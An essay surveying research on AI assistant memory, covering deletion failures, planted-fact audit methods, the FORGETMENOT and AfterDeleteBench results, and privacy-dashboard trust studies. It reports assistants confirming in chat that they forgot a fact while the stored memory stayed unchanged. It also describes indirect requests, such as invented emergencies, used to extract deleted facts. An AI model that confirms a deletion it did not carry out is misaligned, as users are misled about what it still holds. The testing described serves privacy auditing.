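Asking people too often before using a memory is a nuisance. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people who used AI companions and other virtual characters. One wanted to confirm each use of a memory, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete what the companion kept. Some were frustrated when it ignored things they had deliberately told it. The researchers propose four ways to handle a remembered detail: ignore it, let it shape the answer silently, mention it, or ask the user before using it. Two language models judged the resulting replies better overall than ordinary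 ones, but people haven't yet compared the two.

After a deletion, the assistant should ask for a missing fact only if the task requires it. It doesn't need to know where someone lives to shorten an email, but it needs a city to recommend a restaurant. It needs a country to give tax advice, and a wrong guess could be expensive.

A default can save the user a question when a mistake would do little harm. The assistant could reply in the app's chosen language, for instance, instead of relying on the deleted guess that the user speaks French. Three kinds of default need more care:

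- The last known value may be out of date. With Paris deleted, the newest address in memory could be the one in Leeds, and the assistant shouldn't treat it as current.
- The phone's location may bring back the deleted fact. If the user is standing in Paris, the assistant will suggest Paris restaurants, and the user may think the deletion failed. A label such as "Using your phone's current location" would explain it.
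- A blank can look like an answer. If someone deletes a nut allergy from memory, the assistant shouldn't plan meals as if they had no allergies. It should ask.

After the user answers, the assistant has the city again, at least for that conversation. Whether it keeps the answer is a separate decision.

### How a deleted fact comes back

The simplest way for an assistant to relearn a fact is to read it again. ChatGPT may do this with old chats when a user turns Memory back on. According to OpenAI, permanently unlocking a locked chat can have a similar effect, because ChatGPT may then use the full conversation for memory. An assistant can also relearn facts from connected apps.

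A fact can seem to be gone for months and then reappear, because ChatGPT searches the chat history only when the context seems likely to help. The Paris user might test the deletion by asking about bread recipes, see no mention of the city and conclude that it worked. A later question about trains could still turn up the old chat.

Background maintenance makes this more likely. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process called dreaming, which reorganises an assistant's memory and corrects mistakes in it. According to 杨's Chinese summary, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), the model rereads old conversation logs while idle, fixes wrong notes and fills gaps in its knowledge. Such a process could treat a memory the user deleted on purpose as a gap. If the logs still mention Paris, it might put the fact back.

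A company could try to prevent this with a block list, but an entry such as "Don't remember that this user moved to Paris" still records the move, so anyone who reads the list learns what the user wanted to hide. Scrambling the entries, as California's DROP platform does with people's details, offers little protection when there are few possible values. A computer could scramble all 100,000 possible five-digit door codes and compare the results with the list almost instantly, and it could do the same with the names of cities. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from doing this, but not the company that holds the key. A scrambled entry for "Paris" also won't match "the French capital".

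A builder has better options, though each gives something up:

| What the system blocks | What the block reveals | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| New memories from particular chats or emails, identified by number | That the user restricted those items | Other useful facts in the same items |
| A whole category, such as "where I live" | That the user considers the category private | The assistant can't remember Lyon either |
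| The exact fact, in scrambled form | The fact itself, if someone can guess it | Little, but differently worded versions get through |
| Nothing, but the assistant asks before saving anything in that category | That the user considers the category private | Some time spent answering |

For the Paris user, blocking by item number would cover the old chats and the relocation email, but not new messages. It needs no description of the fact, and the system can remove each block when the item is gone. If the user later types "I'm in Paris, where can I get lunch?", they want the assistant to use the city now but may not want it to remember the city. The assistant could answer, then offer "Remember where I live?" with "no" as the default.

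### What happened at YouTube and Instagram

Recommendation services also build a picture of someone from their history, and they faced these choices before AI assistants did. In August 2023, YouTube announced that people who had turned off their watch history and had little earlier history would no longer get recommendations on their home page, which would be almost empty apart from a search bar. YouTube said this would make it clearer which features relied on watch history and would suit people who preferred to search.

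YouTube can't base recommendations on a history it doesn't have, but it could have filled the page with popular videos or new ones from channels the person subscribed to instead of leaving it empty. An empty page suits people who want fewer distractions, but it gives others a reason to turn tracking back on.

In November 2024, Instagram announced a test of a reset button that clears a person's recommendations across Explore, Reels and the main feed. The service then starts learning again from what they look at. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned that the app would be much less interesting at first. A reset suits someone who is bored with cooking videos, but not someone who wants Instagram to stop inferring that they are pregnant, because viewing a few similar posts could lead to the same inference. Resetting recommendations is also different from erasing the history behind them,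 so the developers of an assistant with a "Start fresh" button would have to explain which it does.

A company pressures people to keep their data stored when it disables features that would work without it. An assistant that doesn't know the user's city can't find lunch nearby until the user names one, but it can still translate letters. Disabling restaurant search until the user turned memory back on would be pressure, much like the loss of connected services when Gemini's Keep Activity setting is off.

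A notice such as "You'll need to name a city when you ask for places nearby" would show users what they are losing without pressuring them to keep the data.

### When less memory gives better answers

Stored information often isn't helpful, so warning people that they will lose personalisation by deleting it can be misleading. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes making pretend investments with an AI chatbot for fun. Almost six months later, while Grush was planning real investments, the chatbot brought up one of the pretend stocks and reported how much it had gained.

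Outdated rules can be harder to notice than outdated facts. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to find only peer-reviewed work. As more of the useful material appeared in preprints and company papers, the tool left it out for months without showing an error. Illingworth found the cause only by reading the memory file.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated memories affect performance in *TEPA*, using a simulation where the right way to do a task changed. After the change, a system that kept every old memory active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a system with no memory. TEPA, which retires a memory when newer evidence contradicts it, succeeded 95.0% of the time. The tests used simple programs in place of a language model and labelled each fact so that contradictions were easy to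 spot, so a real assistant would probably gain less.

The paper also gives a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let *ξ* be the chance that an outdated fact reaches the prompt, *η* the chance that the model follows it, and *b* the improvement that comes from memories that are still correct. Memory makes answers worse overall when:

*ξ* × *η* > *b*

If an old address is included in the prompt half the time and the model uses it in 80% of those cases, 40% of answers will be wrong. The rest of the memory would have to improve the success rate by more than 40 percentage points to make up for this.

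But TEPA keeps retired memories in an archive, so it suppresses them rather than deleting them. The "forgetting" in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) is also suppression, because the system keeps old observations in storage and selects which ones the model may use for each question. In one set of comparisons, the version without this filter scored lowest. Suppression is enough for a user who has moved from Paris to Lyon and may need the old address for a tax form, but not for someone who wants the address erased.

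The harm from old memories also varies between systems. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) added outdated records to several memory designs and found statistically significant harm in only one. In the study's hardest tasks, agents retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30, so having the right fact doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. A warning that deletion will make answers much worse may therefore be wrong, and a company should test the effect before writing one.

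Anthropic's November report is strong evidence that a good memory is worth keeping. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 on a series of database questions with memory and 0.655 without, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The summary adds that unverified guesses and outdated notes interfered with later tasks. Anthropic also had its models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept nine and won four. But Fable 5 is a much newer model and would probably have played better however many files it kept.

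In another episode from the game, Claude noted the wrong position for a building and kept walking in circles because it trusted the note. It escaped after the dreaming process compared the note with the original log and corrected it. An assistant can make that kind of repair only while the log exists. If someone deletes a chat but keeps the memories made from it, neither they nor the assistant can check those memories, which is another reason for the delete dialogue to offer to remove both.

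## Testing whether the list is complete and the deletion worked

After deleting the record of their move to Paris, the user can ask the assistant, "Do you still know where I live?" A reply such as "No, I've forgotten that" is poor evidence that the record is gone. The model normally bases its reply only on the text in its prompt, so the reply can't show whether a copy survives in an index or a backup. The fact may even still be in the prompt, with an instruction not to mention it.

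In the demonstrations described earlier, ChatGPT and Copilot used facts that a user had asked them to forget. Ohrimenko reported this to the companies, which acknowledged the reports. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tested 135 such requests in 50 invented conversations. After each request, the script had the assistant confirm that it would forget. The researchers fed the conversations to six memory systems and then questioned them. To pass, a system had to avoid revealing the deleted fact in response to any question, including trick questions, and still recall the unrelated facts. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed on none.

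The pass mark was strict, but some systems failed much easier tests. When the memory software Mem0 ran on the model GPT-5.6-Luna, it carried out none of the requests to forget a single fact. Most of these systems treat a request like "forget my address" as another message to store. They are packages for developers, and the delete button in a consumer assistant runs different code. But they show that an assistant can confirm a deletion in chat without changing the stored memory.

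### A test with planted facts

A better test uses invented facts and three new accounts with the same plan and settings. The tester enters the facts into two of the accounts, then deletes them from one. The third account never receives them.

1. **Invent the facts.** Choose values that are hard to guess, such as an unusual street name or a six-digit locker code. Blood type is a bad choice because there are only eight common ones. Cover several subjects, since an assistant may save a hobby but not a diagnosis. Mark some facts for deletion and some to keep.
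2. **Plant them.** Mention the facts in ordinary conversations in the first two accounts. Have the same conversations in the third, with neutral remarks in place of the facts. Write down the wording and the date.
3. **Record the list.** Give the memory time to update, then save the memory page and a data export. Mark each fact as correct, wrong or missing.
4. **Ask questions.** Start with "What do you remember about me?" Then ask for each fact in a new chat without giving it away, for example "What is my locker code?" Also set tasks that need the facts, such as filling in a delivery form. If an answer contains a fact that the list leaves out, the list is incomplete.
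5. **Delete.** Use one control at a time in the first account, because deleting chats and memories together would hide which control had failed. Save any confirmation or receipt.
6. **Wait and ask again.** Repeat the questions in new chats the next day, to see whether the assistant has stopped using the facts. Repeat them once the company's stated deletion period is over, which for a ChatGPT chat means day 31.
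7. **Compare the accounts.** Ask the same questions in all three accounts on the same days.

The comparison shows what each result means:

| Deleted account | Account that kept the fact | Account never told | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals it | Reveals it | Doesn't | The deletion failed or hasn't finished |
| Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | The fact is too easy to guess |
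| Doesn't | Reveals it | Doesn't | The deletion worked, as far as questions can tell |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't | The assistant never stored the fact or refuses to reveal it, so the test shows nothing |

Checking the account that keeps the facts shows whether the system learned them in the first place. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, a system called LangMem, running on a small model, recalled only 21.9% of the target facts when nobody had asked it to forget anything. Without that comparison, most of its failures to learn would have looked like successful deletions.

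Testers can catch a different mistake by asking about facts the user wanted to keep. One model in the same study answered 81 of these questions wrongly, and in 66 of those cases it replied that it didn't have the information. A tester who asked only about deleted facts would have given this model credit for refusing to answer almost anything.

The test can also put a deleted fact back. If an answer reveals the locker code, the assistant may save it again from the new chat. Saleh and colleagues tested this in 76 cases where the model Qwen had revealed a deleted secret. In a later session, Qwen revealed 64 of the secrets when its earlier answer had not been saved to memory, and all 76 when it had. Two other models showed no consistent effect. A tester can avoid the problem by using temporary chats, if those chats can read existing memories, or by deleting each test chat before starting the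 next.

Someone also has to read at least a sample of the replies. In one of Saleh and colleagues' experiments, the secret appeared in 77 of the model Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's, but the scoring software found none of them because it checked a different field from the one named in the instructions. In another experiment, the researchers removed one of the three parts of each secret code. No model could then give a whole code, but most replies still contained the other two parts, which a tester who counts only complete answers would miss.

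A correction needs its own check, because the assistant may give the new value while still storing the old one. For the move from Paris to Lyon, the tester should ask where the user lives now and where they lived before. The systems in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* answered questions about the new value fairly well with the two stronger models, but scored 30.5% or less on resisting attempts to extract the old one.

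### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester deletes 83 facts and none of them comes back. The deletion might still fail occasionally. If each deletion has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 83 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^83. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^83 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 83 ≈ 3.6%

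A perfect score in 83 trials is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.5%, or about one deletion in 28. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300. Saleh and colleagues use a more cautious calculation, which allows a true failure rate of up to 7.1% after 50 clean trials and would allow 4.3% after 83.

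The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but deletions of 83 facts in one account are not. If one click deletes them all, they may all disappear together, or all survive because a server missed that account. The result is then strong evidence about that one deletion but weak evidence about the next user's. A company that wants 83 independent trials needs about 83 accounts, with deletions at different times.

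### What FORGETMENOT found in five assistants

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, ran a test of this kind on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, such as diet, employer and medical history. In June and July 2026, their software posed as these people and mentioned the attributes while asking for ordinary help, such as drafting an email. In a second condition, the conversations included pasted text with cues such as "remember", which made most of the assistants store more.

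To test the lists, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They then looked at the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about each attribute separately. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed after the ordinary conversations.

| Assistant | Visible list | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
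| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more attributes than the list did. Gemini and Copilot, whose lists showed none of the attributes, account for much of this gap. The average gap for the other three systems was 13.6 points. Asking "What do you remember about me?" revealed little more than the list did, so a user who relies on it could miss about half of what specific questions would reveal.

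Some facts came out in Claude's answers without appearing on its list, even though its figures appear to match perfectly. The three methods together found 31.3% of the attributes, more than the list showed. Combining the methods in this way raises the average gap for all five assistants to about 28 points.

Some answers may have come from chats that the researchers had deleted but the company hadn't finished removing, so these gaps don't prove that the companies keep secret notes. Repeating the questions also uncovered more attributes. ChatGPT gave the correct value in only 35.0% of its answers, but it revealed about twice that share of the attributes at least once. Whatever the source, the assistants could use facts that their lists left out, and users can't select those facts for deletion.

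The wording of a question also mattered. While its memory was intact, Copilot didn't reveal a person's age when asked directly but did while carrying out a task. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, however, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came from the first question. Their model received its whole memory with every question, whereas a commercial assistant usually searches its memory for relevant items and may refuse some requests, so a tester should vary the wording more with a commercial assistant.

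### What came back after deletion

The researchers then deleted the saved memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. The next table shows how often the assistants' answers contained the correct value. The "indirect requests" were tasks, invented emergencies and similar attempts to get an assistant to reveal a fact. Replika's first figure is calculated from the average for all five assistants.

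| Assistant | Direct questions, saved memories kept | Direct questions, everything deleted | Indirect requests, everything deleted | Direct questions, everything deleted, pasted cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% |

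After the ordinary conversations, direct questions recovered none of the facts from Gemini and 26.7% of them from ChatGPT. The facts ChatGPT still revealed included ulcerative colitis and the approval of a US work visa, which would be very hard to guess.

The 48-hour wait is too short to show whether a company broke its promise, because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. ChatGPT's 26.7% might have fallen to zero by day 31. But a user who deletes a diagnosis reasonably expects the assistant to stop mentioning it immediately, so even two days is too long for that user.

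Jarin and colleagues don't report a comparison with accounts that had never received the facts. They tried to rule out guesses by choosing unusual values, and used an older language model, GPT-2, to check that these were hard to predict. This works well for names and card numbers, but less well for gender, marital status or the number of adults in a household, where even a rare value is one of only a few possibilities. After the conversations with pasted cues, ChatGPT's correct answers included relationship status and alcohol use, and some of those could have been lucky guesses.

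That comparison matters most for Copilot's results. After ordinary conversations, deleting its saved memories only lowered the rate from 24.8% to 23.8%, which suggests that the deletion failed or that many answers were guesses. But in the condition where Copilot had stored more, only 1.9% came back after deletion. Deletion may have taken longer for some accounts. The test used only two invented people, so a problem with one account could change the result considerably.

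Grading errors also make very low rates uncertain. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 500. An error rate of 1% hardly affects ChatGPT's result, but Claude's 0.6% amounts to about three answers in 500, which could all be grading mistakes. The researchers conclude that all five assistants leaked facts after deletion, but the evidence for Claude is mainly its 5.0% rate in the pasted-cue condition.

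Gemini's zero applies only to deleting chat activity. Google's instructions described an option to delete all memories, but the researchers couldn't find it in their accounts. Claude's topic files and Gemini's Memory summary came out after the test, so the figures for both products' lists may be out of date.

### Comparing with a system that never held the fact

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh and colleagues, October 2026) includes the comparison that FORGETMENOT lacks. The researchers ran two copies of the same system for each of 200 invented profiles. One copy received a secret code, wrote a summary and then deleted the original message. The other went through the same steps with a neutral message.

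A single question recovered 136 of the 200 deleted codes and none from the copies that had never received one, so the model wasn't guessing. In a second set of 200 profiles, with unfamiliar kinds of codes, the same test recovered 128 deleted codes and again none from the copies that had never received one. Removing or rebuilding the affected summaries brought recovery to zero in both sets.

This is strong evidence about the cause, but it comes from a simple setting. The models were small, and the secrets were artificial codes that either appeared exactly or didn't. The experiment also had no third copy that kept the original message, so it can't show how much of the information normally available to the model survived the deletion.

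Natural facts make the comparison more important, because a model can sometimes work them out. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 96 long conversations, each containing one exchange to forget:

| What happened to the exchange | Conversations in which the model revealed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model received an instruction to forget it | 54 of 96 |
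| Software excluded it from the model's working memory | 15 of 96 |
| The model never received it | 13 of 96 |

The last row shows that the software did nearly as well as never storing the exchange. Without that row, it would seem to have failed in almost one conversation in six. The model could get some of the answers from the rest of the conversation or from general knowledge.

In a second experiment, Ramesh sampled 200 answers to each of 18 questions. The model instructed to forget revealed the answer to every question at least once. The edited model revealed three answers, the same three that the model revealed when it had never stored the facts.

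The two-conversation difference between the edited model and the one that never received the exchange could be due to chance. The 96 conversations were three versions each of 32 originals, so Ramesh treated them as 32 groups when calculating the uncertainty. Ramesh points out that the study doesn't prove the two methods are equivalent, because it was too small to rule out a modest difference.

### What receipts and outside audits add

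Questions can reveal only what the assistant finds when it searches its memory. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much this misses from the gap between residual recovery (with all the surviving clues supplied) and native recovery (through the assistant's own search):

Hidden share = (residual recovery − native recovery) ÷ residual recovery

In one of their tests, residual recovery was 44.3% and native recovery was 10.3%, so the hidden share was about 77%. For the same memory design, the hidden share was only 5–9% before deletion. A partial deletion can make an assistant look much cleaner than its storage is, so the tester needs evidence from the storage itself.

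A receipt written by ordinary software can provide some evidence that a deletion worked. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes memory software for AI agents that queries its databases again after a deletion. The software's receipt reports complete erasure only if these queries confirm that the fact is gone from every registered store. Otherwise, it records that something remains. The software also seals the receipt with a code, normally calculated from a secret key, so that someone with the key can detect later changes.

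The receipt is much better evidence than a reply from the assistant, because the software has checked the databases. But the software checks only the stores that developers have registered, and it doesn't erase backups or copies on other machines. The seal shows that nobody has altered the receipt, but not that the receipt was accurate. If a company used the same method and held the key, its users would still have to trust the company.

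An outside auditor with access to the storage can check more. They could plant facts in accounts that the company's staff can't identify as test accounts, delete them, and then search for the planted values in every store, including search indexes and backups. The auditor should also compare the stores named on the receipt with a full inventory of the company's systems, since the receipt won't show data left in a database the company forgot.

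An exact search can miss ordinary facts that remain in a reworded form. To find these, the auditor can follow the provenance records to summaries and other derived data, then give the remaining entries to a model and see what it can infer.

More technical access can reveal fainter traces of a deleted record. Ramesh used an attack that read the probabilities Gemma assigned to possible answers. Given one memory that had deleted a record and one that had never held it, the attack would identify which was which between 53% and 73% of the time across the 16 records tested, compared with 50% by chance. That would hardly matter to someone who wants the assistant to stop recommending Paris bakeries, but it could matter to someone who needs to hide that a record ever existed.

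Outsiders can do only part of this testing without the company's help. Jarin and colleagues' tests took about 400 hours to run. The researchers left out Mistral's assistant because its free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Grok because its bot detection blocked their software. A company could remove these obstacles by giving auditors test accounts.

An audit also goes out of date when the product changes. A builder can run the planted-fact test automatically before each release and publish the conditions along with the score. With invented results, such a report could read:

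In October, we planted one fact in each of 300 test accounts and then deleted it. We asked the system for each fact one day and 31 days after deletion, and it gave none of them either time. It answered correctly for 291 of 300 accounts that kept their facts, and for none of 300 that never received them. An outside auditor searched our live databases and one restored backup and found no copies, but did not check our safety logs.

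## Whether seeing and deleting data leads to warranted trust

Hardly anyone will test a delete button by planting facts in three accounts. Most people will judge an assistant by its memory page and by whether a deleted fact turns up again. The page could make their judgement more accurate or just make them feel better, and most research so far has measured how people feel.

### More trust and better-placed trust

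Warranted trust is also called calibrated trust. In a short paper listed in ACM's *CUI '25* (2025), the proceedings of a conference on conversational interfaces, von Reeken, Salous and Abdenebaoui describe it as an alignment between a user's confidence and a system's reliability. Someone who distrusts an assistant that does delete data is therefore also miscalibrated, and may needlessly give up useful help.

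Suppose two companies sell assistants with identical screens that list memories, put a delete button beside each one and show a receipt after each deletion. When the Paris user deletes the move, Assistant A erases the fact and everything derived from it. Assistant B removes the entry from the list and issues the same receipt, but the fact stays in a search index where the assistant can still find it. B's developers may have forgotten the index rather than intended to deceive anyone.

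Suppose users rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they are that the fact is gone. Both assistants scored 60 before either company had a memory page, and both score 80 with one. The page has raised trust by 20 points in both assistants, though only one deserves it, so it hasn't helped users tell them apart.

If the companies then add the result of an outside audit to the page, the trust scores might become 85 for A and 25 for B. Average trust would drop to 55, below where it started, so a company that tracked only the average would reject this design, even though it is the only one that helps people choose between the two.

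A screen can inform people about deletion only if it looks different when a deletion fails. A status page can do this when the company is honest and its software detects the fault, but not when the company reports success regardless or, like B's developers, doesn't know about the leftover copy. In those cases, users need evidence from an outsider or from the assistant's own answers.

### How people reacted to their Google data

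*Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) tested how viewing Google's My Activity page affected 153 people in the US who had held a Google account for more than three years. Only 36% had visited the page before.

Participants first rated how concerned they were about the amount of information Google collects, and how often they benefited from it. They then signed in and explored their My Activity page for two minutes. Next, a browser extension showed them up to nine of their own records from Search, YouTube and Maps, some a few days old and others about three or 18 months old. After further questions, they rated their concern and benefit again.

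| Rating | Went down | Stayed the same | Went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about the amount collected | 61 people (40%) | 69 (45%) | 23 (15%) |
| How often they benefited | 15 (10%) | 93 (61%) | 45 (29%) |

Seeing the data left people less worried on average and more inclined to think they benefited from its collection. Both shifts were statistically significant and moderate in size.

The paper's abstract gives 25% as the share who would change a setting or their behaviour, but in the detailed results that figure matches only the 39 people who planned to use Google's products differently. More people planned to use the dashboard's controls, with 57 (37%) expecting to change a setting and 56 (37%) expecting to come back to review or delete records. Similar numbers said no to each, and the rest were unsure. People whose concern had risen had about twelve times the odds of planning to use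 Google differently, so the page did work as a warning for a minority.

People's written answers changed much less than their ratings. Before the visit, 79 participants described a privacy concern, and afterwards 72 did. The number who objected to the amount of data rose from 15 to 21. When participants described their first reaction to the page, 54 said it held more than they had expected and 30 said about what they had expected. One wrote, "It's an awful lot of my life on that page."

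The study had no control group, so some of the change might have happened without the page. Participants also read Google's explanations for collecting the data before giving their second ratings, and most found them appropriate, so they may have been responding partly to those explanations. Farke and colleagues report that the people who were most concerned at first were the most likely to become less concerned, but this may partly reflect the five-point scale, since someone at the top can only stay there or move down.

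The study found no clear difference in concern afterwards between people whose accounts held more records than the median and those whose accounts held fewer. If the page had helped people judge their own exposure, those with more records would be expected to worry more, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

Thirty-one participants (20%) suspected that the page didn't show everything Google collected. They had no way to check this from the page.

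### Connecting the records to their use

Google's My Activity lists what people did but not what Google inferred from it. Farke and colleagues suspected that this omission was why it reassured people. A search for running shoes looks harmless to someone who hasn't seen the profile it contributes to.

Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, tested this idea with 170 people in May 2022. Participants looked at up to nine of their own Google records and chose the advertising interests they thought Google had learned from each. They rated their concern before and after this task. They then spent at least 30 seconds looking at the interests Google had actually assigned them and rated their concern a third time.

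Participants' concern did not change significantly when they did the labelling themselves, but it fell moderately once they saw Google's labels. Only 21% of the labels participants had chosen appeared in their Google profile. They had often picked something more specific, such as a sports team, where Google's page listed "sports". Most participants thought Google's labels were at least somewhat accurate, but many found them too general to worry about.

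Each interest label looks harmless, but a long list of them can describe one person quite precisely. Farke and colleagues call this the generic paradox. Google had about 2,450 interests to choose from, so even a few dozen could form an unusual combination.

A memory page could have the same effect. Someone who sees "Health: 6 entries" may feel calmer than someone who reads that the assistant has noted a question about fertility clinics. A builder who puts broad categories on the overview page could include one specific example in each and hide sensitive examples until the user taps them.

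These results don't establish that explaining how a company uses data prevents false reassurance. The two studies gave people different tasks at different times, and participants weren't randomly assigned between them. Concern may also have changed slightly, even though the change wasn't statistically significant. Before the labelling, participants watched a short video from Google about its advertising settings, which may also have influenced them.

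Another finding suggests that a more complete dashboard can reduce trust in a company. Farke and colleagues cite work by Herder and van Maaren, who found that removing derived and inferred data increased trust and reduced perceived risk. People have good reason to feel safer if a company stops making inferences. But if they feel just as safe when the company still makes inferences and only hides them, a less honest dashboard will score better in user surveys than a complete one.

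### When people see a recording they dislike

People reacted less calmly to voice recordings. In *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control*, Sharma and Mondal surveyed 80 US users of Google's voice assistant in September 2020, using data participants shared from their own accounts. The median participant had about 838 stored items, which could be audio clips, transcripts or locations. Most knew Google kept some data, but around 40% were unclear about what kinds. Half had never heard of My Activity.

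The researchers' software sampled each person's recordings and included some from situations likely to be sensitive, such as when the assistant had switched on by accident. Participants wanted to restrict Google's access to 121 of 669 audio clips and 61 of 358 transcripts, or 17.7% of the total. This sampling could have raised the figure, though people's preferences didn't differ significantly between the sensitive categories and the others.

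Sharma and Mondal report that seeing even one sensitive item made people highly likely (80%) to control their data. Participants mostly found the dashboard easy to use, but long-time users more often wanted help with it, presumably because they had more recordings to look through. The researchers therefore built a classifier to pick out sensitive recordings for people to review.

The My Activity participants, by contrast, browsed freely and then saw records that software had picked at random by date. The two studies addressed different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that people's reactions depend on which records the company shows them first.

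All three Google studies predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People can check a search history against what they remember searching for, but they can't check an assistant's notes about them this way because they never saw the notes being written. ChatGPT also doesn't show users all of its notes (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*). Users therefore have less basis for being reassured by a memory page than they had with My Activity.

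### What users of AI assistants report

The research on assistants is newer and consists mainly of interviews. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds for *AI Never Forgets* (also known as *Relational Gains, Privacy Strains*). Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They wanted memory to be easier to see, reach and control.

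Seeing the data seems to have unsettled most of these people, whereas My Activity calmed more people than it alarmed. The ChatGPT users may have reacted more strongly because they hadn't expected the notes to exist. Interviews also prompt people to talk about what bothered them, and this study had no before-and-after ratings to compare with Google's. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study also saw inferences from their own ChatGPT histories. On average they were comfortable with the inferences, although most objected to at least one.

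Chen and colleagues also found that users thought of ChatGPT's memory as detailed, accurate and unable to forget. Some of that confidence is misplaced, given the errors in donated histories. Users who assume the notes are accurate also have little reason to look for mistakes.

A small experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a screen. Yan, Fischer and Clos built a chatbot whose memory users could inspect as a diagram of linked facts. According to the abstract of their pilot study in ACM's proceedings, they compared it with a version without memory and one with memory that users couldn't see. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent and safe each chatbot seemed. Hidden memory lowered the ratings and visible memory improved them.

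The researchers call this result tentative. If it holds up, it shows that making memory visible can raise people's opinion of a chatbot that remembers things, but not whether their greater sense of safety was warranted. A higher rating could be reasonable, since people who have inspected the diagram know more about the chatbot than those who haven't. But the experiment didn't test a diagram that left facts out, and people might have liked that version just as much.

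Taheri and colleagues' interviews with 12 disabled people suggest that seeing what an assistant stores could affect what users disclose. Five participants discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where it got the information, and all five liked the idea. One called the ability to see and delete memories "a safety net, a safeguard." Another, who is blind and works in assistive technology, shared as little as possible because they doubted that companies protect people's data, but expected to share more if they could see what the assistant would save and had more control over it.

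Whether sharing more would be wise depends on who receives the information. Taheri and colleagues write that anything a user types has two recipients, the assistant and the company that runs it. Six participants thought mainly about the assistant. They tended to find it easier to tell things to than a person, because it wouldn't judge them or cancel on learning that they were blind, as some rideshare drivers had done to one participant. Three thought more about the company, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted.

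A memory page mostly shows what the assistant may bring up in a later chat, and usually leaves out safety logs and training sets. Someone who mainly worries that the assistant will awkwardly remind them of their diagnosis can learn a lot from the page, but someone who worries about a data breach, or about what the company does with the diagnosis, may learn almost nothing and still feel reassured.

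One participant regularly asked each assistant what it knew about them, judged the answers about 90% right and corrected the rest. This is more checking than most people do. But FORGETMENOT found that asking this way can miss about half of what an assistant will reveal when asked about specific facts, so even this careful user could be overconfident.

Another participant thought more control would help only if they could already trust the AI with the information. A memory page could not fix what had gone wrong in an early conversation, when they asked ChatGPT for work that suited their needs and it advised them to get better at handling criticism.

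### Two explanations for the drop in concern

Perhaps people feared something worse than the truth, and looking at the data corrected them. Before opening My Activity, 29 participants (19%) attributed their concern to unknowns, such as how Google used their information or who could see it. Someone who had imagined recorded phone calls might reasonably be relieved to see a page of old searches and map directions. The page also lets people delete their data. If Google erases what they delete, they are safer, and a drop in concern is justified.

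Participants who found more on the page than they had expected outnumbered those who found what they had expected. That is a difficulty for this explanation, because people who had feared the worst should have found less than they expected. They could still have been relieved about the kind of data while being surprised by the amount, but the study didn't ask them beforehand what they thought Google had.

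The other explanation is that showing people they have control makes them less cautious without making them safer. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein compare this with seat belts. Research they cite suggests that drivers who wear seat belts take more risks, which cancels part of the benefit and endangers pedestrians and cyclists.

To test for a similar effect in privacy, they invited 132 students to fill in a profile for a new campus networking site. The survey had 40 optional questions, some intrusive. One group was told that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. Random selection halved each student's chance of exposure, but it also meant that students no longer controlled whether their answers would be published.

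The second group had less to fear, yet its members answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the group that was certain of publication. Multiplying each rate by the chance of publication gives the share of intrusive questions whose answers would become public:

- certain publication: 80.8% × 1 = 80.8%
- random publication: 61.5% × 0.5 ≈ 30.8%

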